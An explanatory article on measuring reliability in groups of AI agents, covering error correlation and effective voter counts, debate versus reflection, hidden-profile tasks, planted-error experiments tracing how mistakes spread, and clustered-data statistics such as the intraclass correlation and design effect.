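Agents in a nominal group have no contact with each other, but they can still make the same errors. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran without suggesting a subject, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures. These tasks had no right answer, so they can't be used to measure how often agents share an error.

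The effective number of voters expresses a group's loss of independence as a number. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' correctness, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. If each of *n* agents is right with probability *p*, the share of right votes has variance

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

A group of *m* independent agents would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The two variances are equal when

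*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates variance. Five agents count as 2.8 independent voters if *r* is 0.2, 1.7 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. Adding agents cannot raise *m* above 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand agents count as slightly fewer than two independent voters.

The majority's accuracy falls accordingly. Suppose the five agents that are each right 60% of the time share a single judgement on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.5, and the majority is right 64.1% of the time instead of 68.3%.

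Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured error correlations in 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to misleading questions. Li and Hai assume that each model gives a case an underlying score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff, and they estimate the correlation between these scores. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.58 on cases that deserved approval and 0.60 on cases that did not. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and a majority vote over three samples barely improved on a single sample.

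These figures cannot be used directly in the formula above, because votes correlate less than the scores behind them. If approvals and rejections are equally common, a score correlation of 0.6 implies a vote correlation of 0.41, which makes five agents equivalent to 1.9 independent voters. In Li and Hai's simplest model, even an infinitely large committee is sometimes wrong. If its members are each right 80% of the time and their scores correlate at 0.6, the majority is wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for one member and zero under Condorcet's theorem for independent voters.

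The correlation between agents' errors can also depend on the true state of the world. Suppose a group declares a reservoir adequate only if all five agents approve, and each agent wrongly approves 20% of inadequate reservoirs. If their errors are independent, all five approve an inadequate reservoir only 0.03% of the time. If they share one judgement on 60% of inadequate reservoirs and err independently on the rest, all five approve 12% of the time. Unanimous approval would then be weak evidence that a reservoir is adequate, even if the agents' errors on adequate reservoirs are independent. Testing only adequate reservoirs would not reveal this problem.

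Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations on half of their cases and used them to predict the losses from committees' mistakes on the other half. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in losses between committees and voting rules, compared with 84% when they assumed independence. About 82% of their voting rules' improvement over a simple majority came from accounting for the different losses caused by wrong approvals and wrong rejections, rather than from accounting for correlations.

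### Debate compared with reflection

Agents that discuss a question also get more time to think about it, and a reflection baseline separates the effect of the discussion from that of the extra time. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a model the same question and had each answer alone. In the debate condition, the agents then read one another's answers and revised their own for three rounds. In the reflection condition, the agents received the same prompts for three rounds, but with their peers' answers removed. The researchers tested three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters on 2,400 questions, 1,700 of which had a reference answer.

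For two models, the majority was right about 1.2 percentage points more often after debate than in the initial vote. The third model's gain of 0.5 points was indistinguishable from zero. The initial vote takes much less computing than a full debate, so these gains could come from the extra computing. Compared with reflection, which had as many rounds, debate's gains were inconclusive for the first two models. The third model did better with debate than with reflection, but partly because reflection made it less accurate.

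Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. All three agents ended with the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reflection. In runs of twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of groups that initially disagreed became unanimous with debate, compared with about 36% with reflection. On those questions, the three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the reflecting agents. This corresponds to correlations between agents of about 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 with reflection.

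Among groups that began split two to one and ended the three-round debate unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer. Agreeing with that majority adds little accuracy. If three independent, equally reliable agents choose between two options, the majority in a two-to-one split is right exactly as often as a single agent. But a user who sees all three agree may think their answer is much more likely to be right than a single agent's.

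Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% under reflection. Many of the reasons in a debate transcript may therefore come after the decision they appear to explain.

### Hidden profiles

Batra's agents all had the same information, so discussion could help them reason but not give them new facts. Hidden profiles test whether a group can pool facts that different members hold. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the idea with seven facts that favour option A and four that favour option B. Each of three members knows all four facts for B but only three for A, one that everyone has and two that nobody else has. Every member therefore prefers B at first,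 although the group's combined information favours A by seven to four.

Discussion may fail to correct this because a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). On average the group hears 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B. Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which favors B further.

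In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and the others had four each. In one condition, each student read only two of A's positive attributes but all four of B's. The groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred before they met. When every member had all the information, groups chose A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

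Hidden profiles have two natural baselines, which can lead to opposite conclusions about a group. The first is how well its members decide without discussion. *Process gains in group decision making* estimates a group's potential by averaging the quality of its members' decisions before discussion. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares discussion with an independent vote, because asking one agent repeatedly cannot supply facts it lacks. The second baseline is an agent or group with all the facts. The GPT-4.1 groups in Li, Naito and Shirado's study scored 22.5 points above the first baseline but 50 points below the second.

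Improvement over the independent vote does not prove that the agents pooled their facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents running Llama 3.1 8B a hidden profile with four options. The model was right 92.5% of the time when it had all the evidence, but in the hidden profile an independent vote was right only 7.7% of the time and debate 18.2%. When the agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' arguments, they were right 24.8% of the time, almost exactly the 25% expected from random choice. A hidden profile makes members do worse than chance, so anything that disturbs their first impression, including irrelevant text, can raise the score.

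Anthropic's experiment of August 2026 used stronger models. The facts were divided among four agents, who discussed a decision, such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. Anthropic counted the episodes in which the best option won a majority, which were about 85% for Mythos 5 groups and 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. Lone agents with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, so dividing the facts lowered accuracy by about 15 points for Mythos 5 groups and at least 60 points for the others.

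Comparing a score with the ceiling does not show whether discussion helped. A score of 36% would be an improvement if few agents had favoured the best option before they talked, but a decline if half of them had. The chance level depends on how votes combine. If all four agents follow one coin toss, the best option wins half the time. If each agent tosses its own coin and a tie counts as a failure, the best option wins 5 times in 16, or 31%. Scores near the top of the 17% to 36% range may therefore be no worse than guessing.

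### What tasks with known answers leave out

The known answer in a hidden profile is right only in a narrow sense. Stasser and Titus call an option the best if most of the information available to the group supports it, but they add that this does not make it correct. The task's designers also choose the facts and make sure the decisive ones are true. In real work, an agent that makes a surprising claim may be wrong, as agent 3 is, so the trust that helps a group solve a hidden profile can also spread an error.

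The solo ceiling also assumes that one agent can take in all the evidence. That is realistic for a choice between two properties, but not for a project whose files exceed any agent's context window. Groups may be the only option for such projects, so a group's shortfall on small tasks does not show that a single agent would do better on large ones.

Some open-ended work allows a partial check. A reviewer can test whether a reported security flaw is real, so Anthropic could compare how many real flaws its coordinated and separate agents found. But nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained, so the comparison can't show what share the agents missed.

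When a task has no known answer, researchers have to rely on indirect measures. Anthropic also had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and tracked what share of the agents' proposed code changes entered the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did well on this measure largely because their agents avoided working on the same files. All the models produced poor games, with inscrutable interfaces and steep learning curves. The share of accepted changes alone would not have revealed the agents' avoidance of shared files or the poor quality of the games. Researchers can add a known answer to this kind of work by placing a single checkable fact in the task and tracking what the group does with it.

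## Planting an error and following it through the group

Planting an error lets researchers study a rare mistake in fewer runs. Suppose agent 3 misreads a correct report in 1 run out of 100, and 12% of these mistakes reach the final answer. Researchers who wait for the mistake need 10,000 runs to see about 12 wrong answers. If they give agent 3 a faulty report every time, they need only 100. But the 12% applies only to runs that contain the error. To get the rate of wrong answers from this error across all runs, they have to multiply 12% by the error's natural rate of 1%, which they can measure only in unaltered runs, giving 0.12%.

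Planting an error also lets researchers test whether it causes the group to fail. Agents tend to make mistakes on questions that are difficult for the whole group. If a report has confusing tables, agent 3 may misread the daily use and agent 4 the capacity. Groups in which agent 3 errs would then fail more often even if its error never spread. When researchers choose at random which runs receive the error, difficult questions are equally likely with and without it, so a difference in failure rates too large for chance can be attributed to the error.

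### Comparing altered and unaltered runs

A paired design for the reservoir group has five steps:

1. Choose the questions and fix the model, prompts, tools and token budget.
2. Run the group on each question many times with the correct report, and many times with daily use changed to 65,000 in agent 3's copy. Mix the two kinds of run in random order, so that any change in the model provider's service affects both.
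3. Pass the correct report through the same software that alters the faulty one, so that side effects of the software appear in both.
4. Check the log of each altered run to confirm that agent 3 received the wrong figure.
5. For each question, subtract the failure rate of the unaltered runs from that of the altered runs, then average the differences over all questions.

Both kinds of run need repeating because the group can fail without a planted error and succeed with one. If it fails in 1 of 20 unaltered runs and 4 of 20 altered runs on one question, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion. With similar results on 50 questions, the standard error of the average effect on those questions falls to about 1.4 points. Using the same seed for both runs does little to reduce this uncertainty, because once the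 altered figure changes a single word in a message, the random numbers apply to different choices and the runs diverge.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a small benchmark of this kind, with 275 runs of five agent systems in which each faulty run has a fault-free counterpart on the same input. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the design in more than 29,000 executions, on 100 tasks that include web shopping, software repair and office work. A program between the agents could lose, delay, shorten or alter a message, and in the unaltered runs it passed on every message as sent. Each task ran three times under each condition, for three models and three ways of connecting the agents. In the main experiment, the researchers scheduled 16,200 faults and confirmed that 15,882 took effect. The other 318 runs ended before the fault could occur, and the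 researchers left them out of the analysis. Such exclusions can bias a comparison if unaltered runs that end early stay in, but here they are only 2% of the runs with a scheduled fault.

The groups failed in 80.2% of the runs with a fault. Some of these runs would have failed without the fault, so Zhou and colleagues also separately examined those whose matching unaltered run had succeeded. Of these, 96.5% to 97.2% failed when the agents formed a chain or worked under a supervisor, compared with 36.8% to 61.6% when a second channel carried the evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision.

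This measure can be well above zero even if a fault does nothing. Suppose a group succeeds on a task 70% of the time, with or without the fault, and chance alone decides each run. Then 30% of the faulted runs whose matched unaltered run succeeded will fail. Researchers can estimate this baseline by matching unaltered runs with one another. Losses near 97% are far too high to be mostly chance, but chance could explain part of the 36.8%.

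The 80.2% figure also doesn't measure how often groups fall for false claims, because only one of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment put false content into a message. The others lost, delayed or shortened messages, or replaced them with outdated ones. A run with the right answer could also count as a failure if the required evidence was missing. When the fault was false content, groups with the second channel failed in 3.1% of software repair runs and 99.6% of shopping runs, so an average over tasks is a poor estimate for either one.

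### Following the error stage by stage

Comparing final answers shows how much damage an error does, but not where the group stopped it. Suppose researchers record three more events in each of 200 altered runs.

| Stage | Errors that reach it | Share that get through | Errors stopped |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Another agent adopts the figure | 200 | 0.6 | 80 |
| The figure passes agent 2's review | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
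| The figure survives into agent 1's answer | 60 | 0.4 | 36 |

The error escapes in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% of runs, or 24 of the 200, so the containment rate is 88%. Each share applies only to the errors that passed the previous stage. The same multiplication can help estimate failures too rare to observe directly.

Final accuracy alone would not distinguish this group from one whose agents reject the figure 88% of the time on first reading and never check it again, because both groups give the wrong answer in 12% of altered runs. But if a more convincing error raised adoption to 90%, this group would fail 18% of the time and the other 90%.

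The shares at different stages can depend on one another. Suppose half the planted errors are blatant and half are subtle, and agents adopt 60% of each. Agent 2 catches every blatant error and no subtle ones, which gives the share of 0.5 in the table. A new prompt then stops agents from adopting blatant errors, and overall adoption falls to 30%. Escapes stay at 12%, because every error that now reaches agent 2 is subtle and gets past it. Multiplying by the old shares would wrongly predict a fall to 6%. Researchers therefore have to measure all the stages again after changing one.

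The multiplication also assumes that every uncaught error goes through every stage. If agent 3 can write directly to agent 1, the figure may reach the answer without passing through agent 2, so researchers have to count each route separately.

Checking only final answers can also miss errors that agents adopted. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, groups with the second channel succeeded in every run with a fault, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The groups still reached the right answer because the other channel carried an intact copy. In a related test, the same kind of group failed in all 18 runs when the fault reached both channels.

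In 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records, the group continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% among failures where a message had lost part of its content but was still readable.

### How an error spreads through a discussion

A fixed series of stages suits a group in which work passes from one agent to the next, but in a discussion, several agents can adopt an error and repeat it to one another. *From Spark to Fire* tracks this with S(*t*), the average share of agents that have adopted the error at round *t*. An agent counts as having adopted the error if its message states or relies on it, but not if the message mentions the error only to reject it.

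The spread model has two parameters. In each round, an agent without the error has probability *β* of adopting it from any one colleague who holds it and whose messages it reads. An agent that holds the error drops it with probability *δ*. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the error at round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))].

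The product runs over all agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. If *β* is 0.4 and two colleagues tell agent 5 that the town uses 65,000 cubic metres a day, agent 5 resists both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and adopts the figure with probability 0.64. The model treats the two messages as independent attempts to persuade, even if the second colleague copied the first.

When few agents hold the error, it grows if

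*β* × *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Here *A* records which agents read which, and its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), is the long-run factor by which a signal multiplies per round if every agent passes it to all its readers. This factor is 4 for five agents that all read one another. It is 2 for a hub connected to four other agents, because the hub reaches all four but each of them reaches only the hub. If agents drop the error 20% of the time, the error grows in the fully connected group when *β* exceeds 0.05 and in the hub group when *β* exceeds 0.1.

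For five fully connected agents, the researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025, which puts the group far above the threshold. In a one-way chain, *ρ*(*A*) is zero, so the condition predicts no sustained growth, yet S(t) reached 0.92. An error in a chain never returns to an agent that has already passed it on, but it can still travel to the end. With the estimated *β* of 0.92, it would get through all four links 72% of the time even if each agent had only one chance to adopt it. The threshold therefore indicates whether the spread of an error can sustain itself, but an error can reach the output even when the group is below the threshold.

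These estimates come from runs in which the planted item was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the exact code. The estimates therefore measure how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false figure. The model's curves match the data closely, but each fit used two adjustable parameters and only four time points, so many other models would fit about as well.

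### Predicting the output from each agent's response

The spread model gives all agents the same *β*, although a careful reviewer and a hurried summariser may respond very differently. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's response separately. Its method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), starts from paired runs with and without an inserted error. A language model acting as observer compares the two versions of each agent's input and output and scores the discrepancy from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

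Two equations describe each agent *v*:

*x*ᵥ(in) = *A*ᵥ*f*ᵥ and *x*ᵥ(out) = *M*ᵥ*x*ᵥ(in).

The list *f*ᵥ contains the discrepancies in everything the agent receives, from both the inserted error and other agents' messages. The matrix *A*ᵥ (unrelated to the *A* of the spread model) turns them into the discrepancy of the agent's whole input, and *M*ᵥ turns that into the discrepancy of the agent's output. Because *M*ᵥ is a four-by-four matrix, a factual error in the input can also predict, for example, less faithfulness to sources in the output. Yu and colleagues fit both matrices by ridge regression, which minimises squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large entries, and they allow no negative entries.

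Suppose that, in a single channel, the altered report has a discrepancy of 0.8 and agent 3 passes on 0.9 of what it receives, so its message has a discrepancy of 0.72. Agent 4 reads only that message and passes on half, so its own message has a discrepancy of 0.36. Agent 1 gives the two messages equal weight, so its input has a discrepancy of 0.54. It also passes on half, so the predicted discrepancy in the final answer is 0.27. REPA needs only the discrepancy at the source for this prediction, because it calculates the later ones.

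For a whole workflow, the prediction is

*ŷ* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MBz*.

The source discrepancy *z* enters through *B*, and *M* applies the response of the agents that receive it. Each multiplication by *W* carries the result over one more message and through the agent that reads it. *L* is the number of messages on the longest path, and *C* selects the final output. If an agent speaks in several rounds, each turn counts as a separate step, so the sum always has a finite number of terms.

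Yu and colleagues tested REPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, with three Qwen models and six ways of organising a group. They ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded to an inserted error, relative to the size of the change at the source. The rank correlation between REPA's ordering and the correct one averaged 0.84 over the three models, where 1 would be a perfect match. A direct regression from the source to the final output, which ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47. But REPA predicted the size of the discrepancies only slightly better than the regression did, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25. It is therefore more useful for choosing between two designs than for forecasting how much damage an error will do.

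A wider test covered ten domains, including DNA, black holes and Roman history, and used separate questions for fitting and testing. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The average error was 0.02 for DNA but 0.39 for photosynthesis, although the ranking was good in both.

The model cannot represent an agent that rejects a blatant error but accepts a subtle one. It has no negative entries, so a larger discrepancy in the input can never predict a smaller one in the output. A discrepancy is also not always harmful, because the unaltered run may be wrong and the altered one may correct it. In the prediction experiments, the observer received information about the inserted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. This information may have made its scores for different agents more alike. Direct regression used the same scores, so the comparison between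 the two methods is probably more reliable than either method's correlation alone.

In the experiments, errors also did more harm when more agents received them. When the error was in the shared input, the groups' accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In the reservoir example, a faulty report in the shared folder would probably do much more harm than agent 3's faulty copy, because no agent could look up the correct figure.

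### Whether planted errors behave like natural ones

The main objection to these experiments is that natural errors may differ from planted ones in wording, plausibility and position. A single altered number in an otherwise sound run would be unusual among the 95 failed multi-agent runs whose errors Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabricated fact or result. Misread or overlooked observations, the closest natural counterpart to a wrong figure, made up 11%. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated error contributed to the failure.

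A language model traced the errors without a systematic check by human annotators, and the sample contains only failed runs. Both limitations affect the study's most striking result, that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before they failed and that agents mostly ignored it. If evidence had stopped an error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

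Researchers can also follow errors that arise naturally. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked them through 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, with each agent revising the previous one's text. In three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The changes to individual claims help explain both declines. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of claims were classed as corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% remained false and 7.3% became worse. Agents also deleted 11.4% of claims and wrongly "corrected" another 3.8%. A lower hallucination score can therefore reflect lost content as well as repaired errors.

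The cause of the improvement is less clear. The average score for GPT-5.3 equals the average for the first position in the chain, and the average for Llama 3 70B equals that for the third, which implies that the main experiment always used the models in the same order. The fall in scores could therefore come from Llama's lower error rate instead of from revision. A separate test with different orders suggests that both contributed. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.418 when it wrote first. When Llama came last, they were 0.263 and 0.271.

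Harvesting combines natural errors with the control of a planted design. Researchers collect mistakes that agents made in unaltered runs and insert them, in the original wording, into new runs on the same tasks. They should include mistakes that the group corrected, because mistakes from failed runs have already proved hard to stop. They can weight the results by how common each kind of error is. If wrong figures escape 12% of the time and wrong decisions 30%, and natural errors are 30% figures and 70% decisions, the weighted escape rate is 24.6%, about twice what a study that planted only wrong figures would have reported.

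Varying the placement shows whether a result depends on where the error enters. *From Spark to Fire* reports that a false notice reached every agent in one hub-and-spoke system when it started at the hub, but only 9.7% of agents when it started elsewhere. Timing also matters. Zhou and colleagues dropped a tool's result in 110 matched runs on website administration. In 82 runs, the agents received a later table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the message was lost after the agents had finished using the site, all 110 runs failed because the agents never went back. Wang and colleagues found that natural errors typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, so a study that plants errors only at the start or just before the final answer may miss the usual case.

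The way an error is inserted can also affect how agents respond to it. In *From Spark to Fire*, the original notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents normally follow, so its spread partly reflects obedience. An error in an odd format could instead make agents suspicious. To check whether the editing itself has an effect, researchers can add a third set of runs in which the same software rewords agent 3's report but leaves the figure at 50,000, then compare the results with those of the unaltered runs. They can also search the transcripts for remarks about tampering or tests. An agent that questions 65,000 because the shared report gives 50,000 should count as correcting the error, but not one that has only noticed a sign of the experiment, such as a changed typeface.

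## Why the group, not the agent, is the unit of analysis

After planting an error and recording each agent's conclusion, researchers have to decide how many observations they have. Suppose ten groups of ten agents answer the reservoir question. Five of the groups receive a faulty report, and at the end each agent states a figure for daily use. This produces 100 figures, but agents in the same group have read one another's messages. If one agent's message persuades the other nine, their nine wrong figures come from a single event.

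*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, here one agent's answer, from the unit of analysis, the level at which researchers draw their conclusion. In this experiment the researchers gave the faulty report to whole groups, so the unit of analysis is the group and the sample size is ten.

### How group members come to resemble one another

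Kenny, Kashy and Cook (2006), in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, call the scores of two partners nonindependent if they are more alike, or more different, than the scores of two people from different pairs. They list four causes, which David Kenny and Charles Judd described in 1986. All four can occur in groups of agents:

- In a compositional effect, members are alike before they meet, for example because one group runs on one model and the next group on another.
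- In a partner effect, one member changes another's outcome, as when agent 5 adopts the figure in agent 3's message.
- In mutual influence, the effect runs both ways, as when agents 4 and 5 keep raising each other's confidence.
- In common fate, something outside the members affects them all, such as a faulty report in the shared folder.

Assigning agents to groups at random removes only the compositional effect. Common fate can also make agents alike when they never exchange a message.

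### Deriving the intraclass correlation and the design effect

Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the score of agent *i* in group *j*, for example its confidence in the right answer. The simplest model is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ* is the overall average, *a*ⱼ is the amount by which group *j* lies above or below it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the agent's own deviation from its group. If *a* and *e* are unrelated and have variances *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ₑ², each score has variance *σ*ₐ² + *σ*ₑ². Two agents in the same group share *a*ⱼ and nothing else, so the correlation between their scores is

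ICC = *σ*ₐ² / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ₑ²).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore both the correlation between groupmates and the share of total variance that lies between groups. Gonzalez, in *Analysis of Dyad and Group Data*, gives the usual way to estimate it for groups of equal size *m*:

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*m* − 1)MSW).

MSW is the average variance within groups, and MSB is *m* times the variance of the group averages. If group membership made no difference, the two would be about equal. With groups of ten, an MSW of 1, and an MSB of 3.5, the ICC is 2.5 / 12.5 = 0.2.

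The design effect follows from the variance of a group's average, which is *σ*ₐ² + *σ*ₑ²/*m*. Writing *σ*² for the total variance, this equals

*σ*²(ICC + (1 − ICC)/*m*) = (*σ*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ICC).

An average of *m* independent agents would have variance *σ*²/*m*, so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ICC, the design effect. The same factor made five correlated voters count as fewer than five independent ones. At an ICC of 0.2, the design effect for groups of ten is 2.8, so 100 agents in such groups estimate the overall average about as precisely as 36 independent agents would. At an ICC of 1, the 100 agents are equivalent to ten independent agents.

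### Measured values for AI agents

Few studies of agents report an ICC, but *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) does. Eight copies of a Qwen3 model received private briefs, discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. In the two budget scenarios, the ICCs for the change in questionnaire answers were −0.079 and 0.034. For agents that received the same briefs but never talked, they were 0.129 and 0.043. The largest ICC, 0.129, gives a design effect of 1.9, so 40 agents provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

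With five to eight runs per condition, chance would scatter these estimates by about 0.07 to 0.1 around zero even if groupmates were no more alike than agents from different groups. The ICCs therefore give no clear evidence that conversation made groupmates' questionnaire answers more alike, although the study found strong evidence that it changed those answers. Groupmates can be far more alike on the question they discuss, as Batra and colleagues' debating agents were, so an ICC for one outcome is a poor guide to the ICC for another.

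Data can cluster by code repository as well as by group of agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, found ICCs of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 on three measures for work sessions in the same repository.

### False positives when researchers ignore clustering

Musca, Kamiejski and colleagues (2011), in *Data with Hierarchical Structure*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They assigned half of the groups to treatment, then ran a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, as if every member were independent. Such a test should report a difference in 5% of experiments. These are their results for ten groups, with 5,000 simulated experiments for each combination:

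| Members per group | ICC 0.01 | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.3 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 5.1% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 40.4% | 48.8% |
| 50 | 10.9% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 19.2% | 68.3% | 74.4% |

Even an ICC of 0.01 nearly quadruples the false-positive rate in groups of 100. Adding groups does not solve the problem if the analysis stays the same. With 100 groups of ten and an ICC of 0.2, the rate was still 23.4%.

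### Negative correlations and the division of labour

Groupmates can also be less alike than agents from different groups. Suppose every five-agent reservoir group sends exactly one agent to open the shared report, and researchers score each agent 1 if it opened the report and 0 if it did not. Every group then averages 0.2, so MSB is zero and the formula gives an ICC of −1/(*m* − 1), or −0.25, the lowest value possible for groups of five. In a milder case, an ICC of −0.1 gives a design effect of 0.6, so 100 agents provide as much information as about 167 independent ones.

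A test that ignores negative correlation is too cautious. Its false-positive rate falls below the nominal level and it misses more real effects, as Bauer, Sterba and Hallfors (2008) point out in *Evaluating Group-Based Interventions When Control Participants Are Ungrouped*. The usual group model cannot represent negative correlation, because *σ*ₐ² is a variance and cannot be negative. Kenny, Mannetti and colleagues (2002), in *The Statistical Analysis of Data From Small Groups*, therefore proposed a version that treats the similarity of groupmates as a covariance, which can be positive or negative. Zheng and colleagues instead counted their negative ICC as zero when they computed the design effect, which is safer when eight runs are too few to establish that the true value is negative.

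### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to average the scores in each group and compare the averages. If groups are the same size, this leaves the estimated difference between conditions unchanged and corrects only its uncertainty. But researchers can learn little about individual members from the averages. Groups that write longer messages might make more errors even if, within each group, the agents with the longest messages make the fewest. Inferring the relationship within groups from the one between groups is the ecological fallacy, and Musca and colleagues advise against averaging for this reason. This matters less when researchers only want to know how a planted error affects whole groups. Hoyle, Georgesen and Webster (2001) reviewed 15 years of research on human groups and found that averaging was the most common strategy, even in studies of how groups affect their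 members.

Researchers can also keep the individual scores and divide the t statistic by the square root of the design effect. In Musca and colleagues' simulations with ten groups of ten, this correction lowered the false-positive rate from 27.6% to 5.1% at an ICC of 0.2, and from 34.8% to 6.8% at 0.3. The correction relies on an estimate of the ICC, which is imprecise when there are few groups.

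A multilevel model estimates *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ₑ² together with the treatment effect. It can include features of groups, such as who talks to whom, and features of agents, such as message length. However, it requires more groups and stronger assumptions. In simulations from *Evaluating Models for Partially Clustered Designs* (Baldwin, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), such models needed at least 8 groups, and preferably 16, to keep the false-positive rate consistently near 5%. The software may also fail to find a stable solution. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* had this problem with its skewed outcomes and used cluster-robust standard errors instead.

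To compute cluster-robust standard errors, the software fits an ordinary regression and adds up the prediction errors within each cluster. This allows for any pattern of correlation among members, including negative correlation. The method does not estimate how much of the variation lies between groups, and it usually understates the uncertainty when there are few clusters.

A permutation test of whole groups needs the fewest assumptions. If the faulty report had no effect, the researchers could have labelled any five of the ten groups "faulty report" and the results would be the same. The p-value is the share of the 252 possible labellings in which the difference between conditions is at least as large as the one observed. With three groups per condition there are 20 possible labellings, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10 however strong the effect is. With four groups per condition,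 the minimum is 0.029.

Zheng and colleagues report both kinds of p-value for how far agents' questionnaire answers moved:

| Comparison | Runs | p, agents as units | p, runs as units |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Discussion against none, same briefs (first scenario) | 8 and 5 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Discussion and briefs against neither (second scenario) | 8 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.0545 |
| Discussion and briefs against neither, memory module off (first scenario) | 3 and 3 | 0.00000006 | 0.10 |

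The first result holds up well, since 0.0008 is the smallest p-value that comparing eight runs with five can produce. The average change per trait was about 0.18 points larger with discussion, on a five-point scale. The other two comparisons need more runs, even though p-values calculated from individual agents make the evidence look overwhelming.

### Comparing lone agents with teams

Many studies compare teams with agents that work alone. Statisticians call this design partially nested or partially clustered, because only some participants belong to groups. Bauer and colleagues found this design in 30 of 94 randomised trials in health and clinical research, such as comparisons of group therapy with no treatment. Of these 30, 87% treated all participants as independent, 13% treated all as grouped, and none used a model that matched the design.

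A matching model gives a group effect only to agents in teams:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *δT*ᵢⱼ + *a*ⱼ*T*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

*T* is 1 for an agent in a team and 0 for a lone agent, and *δ* is the average effect of working in a team. The scores of lone agents have variance *σ*ₑ², and those of team members have variance *σ*ₐ² + *σ*ₑ². Researchers can also let *σ*ₑ² differ between lone agents and team members, since discussion may make agents more uniform.

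Baldwin and colleagues simulated such studies with 2 to 16 teams and ICCs from 0 to 0.3. Analyses that ignored the teams produced false positives 13% to 18% of the time on average and up to 50% in the worst case. Entering each team as a fixed category did no better, because that test applies only to the teams in the study. The matching model averaged 5% to 6% false positives when the researchers also adjusted for the small number of teams, though it performed poorly with only two.

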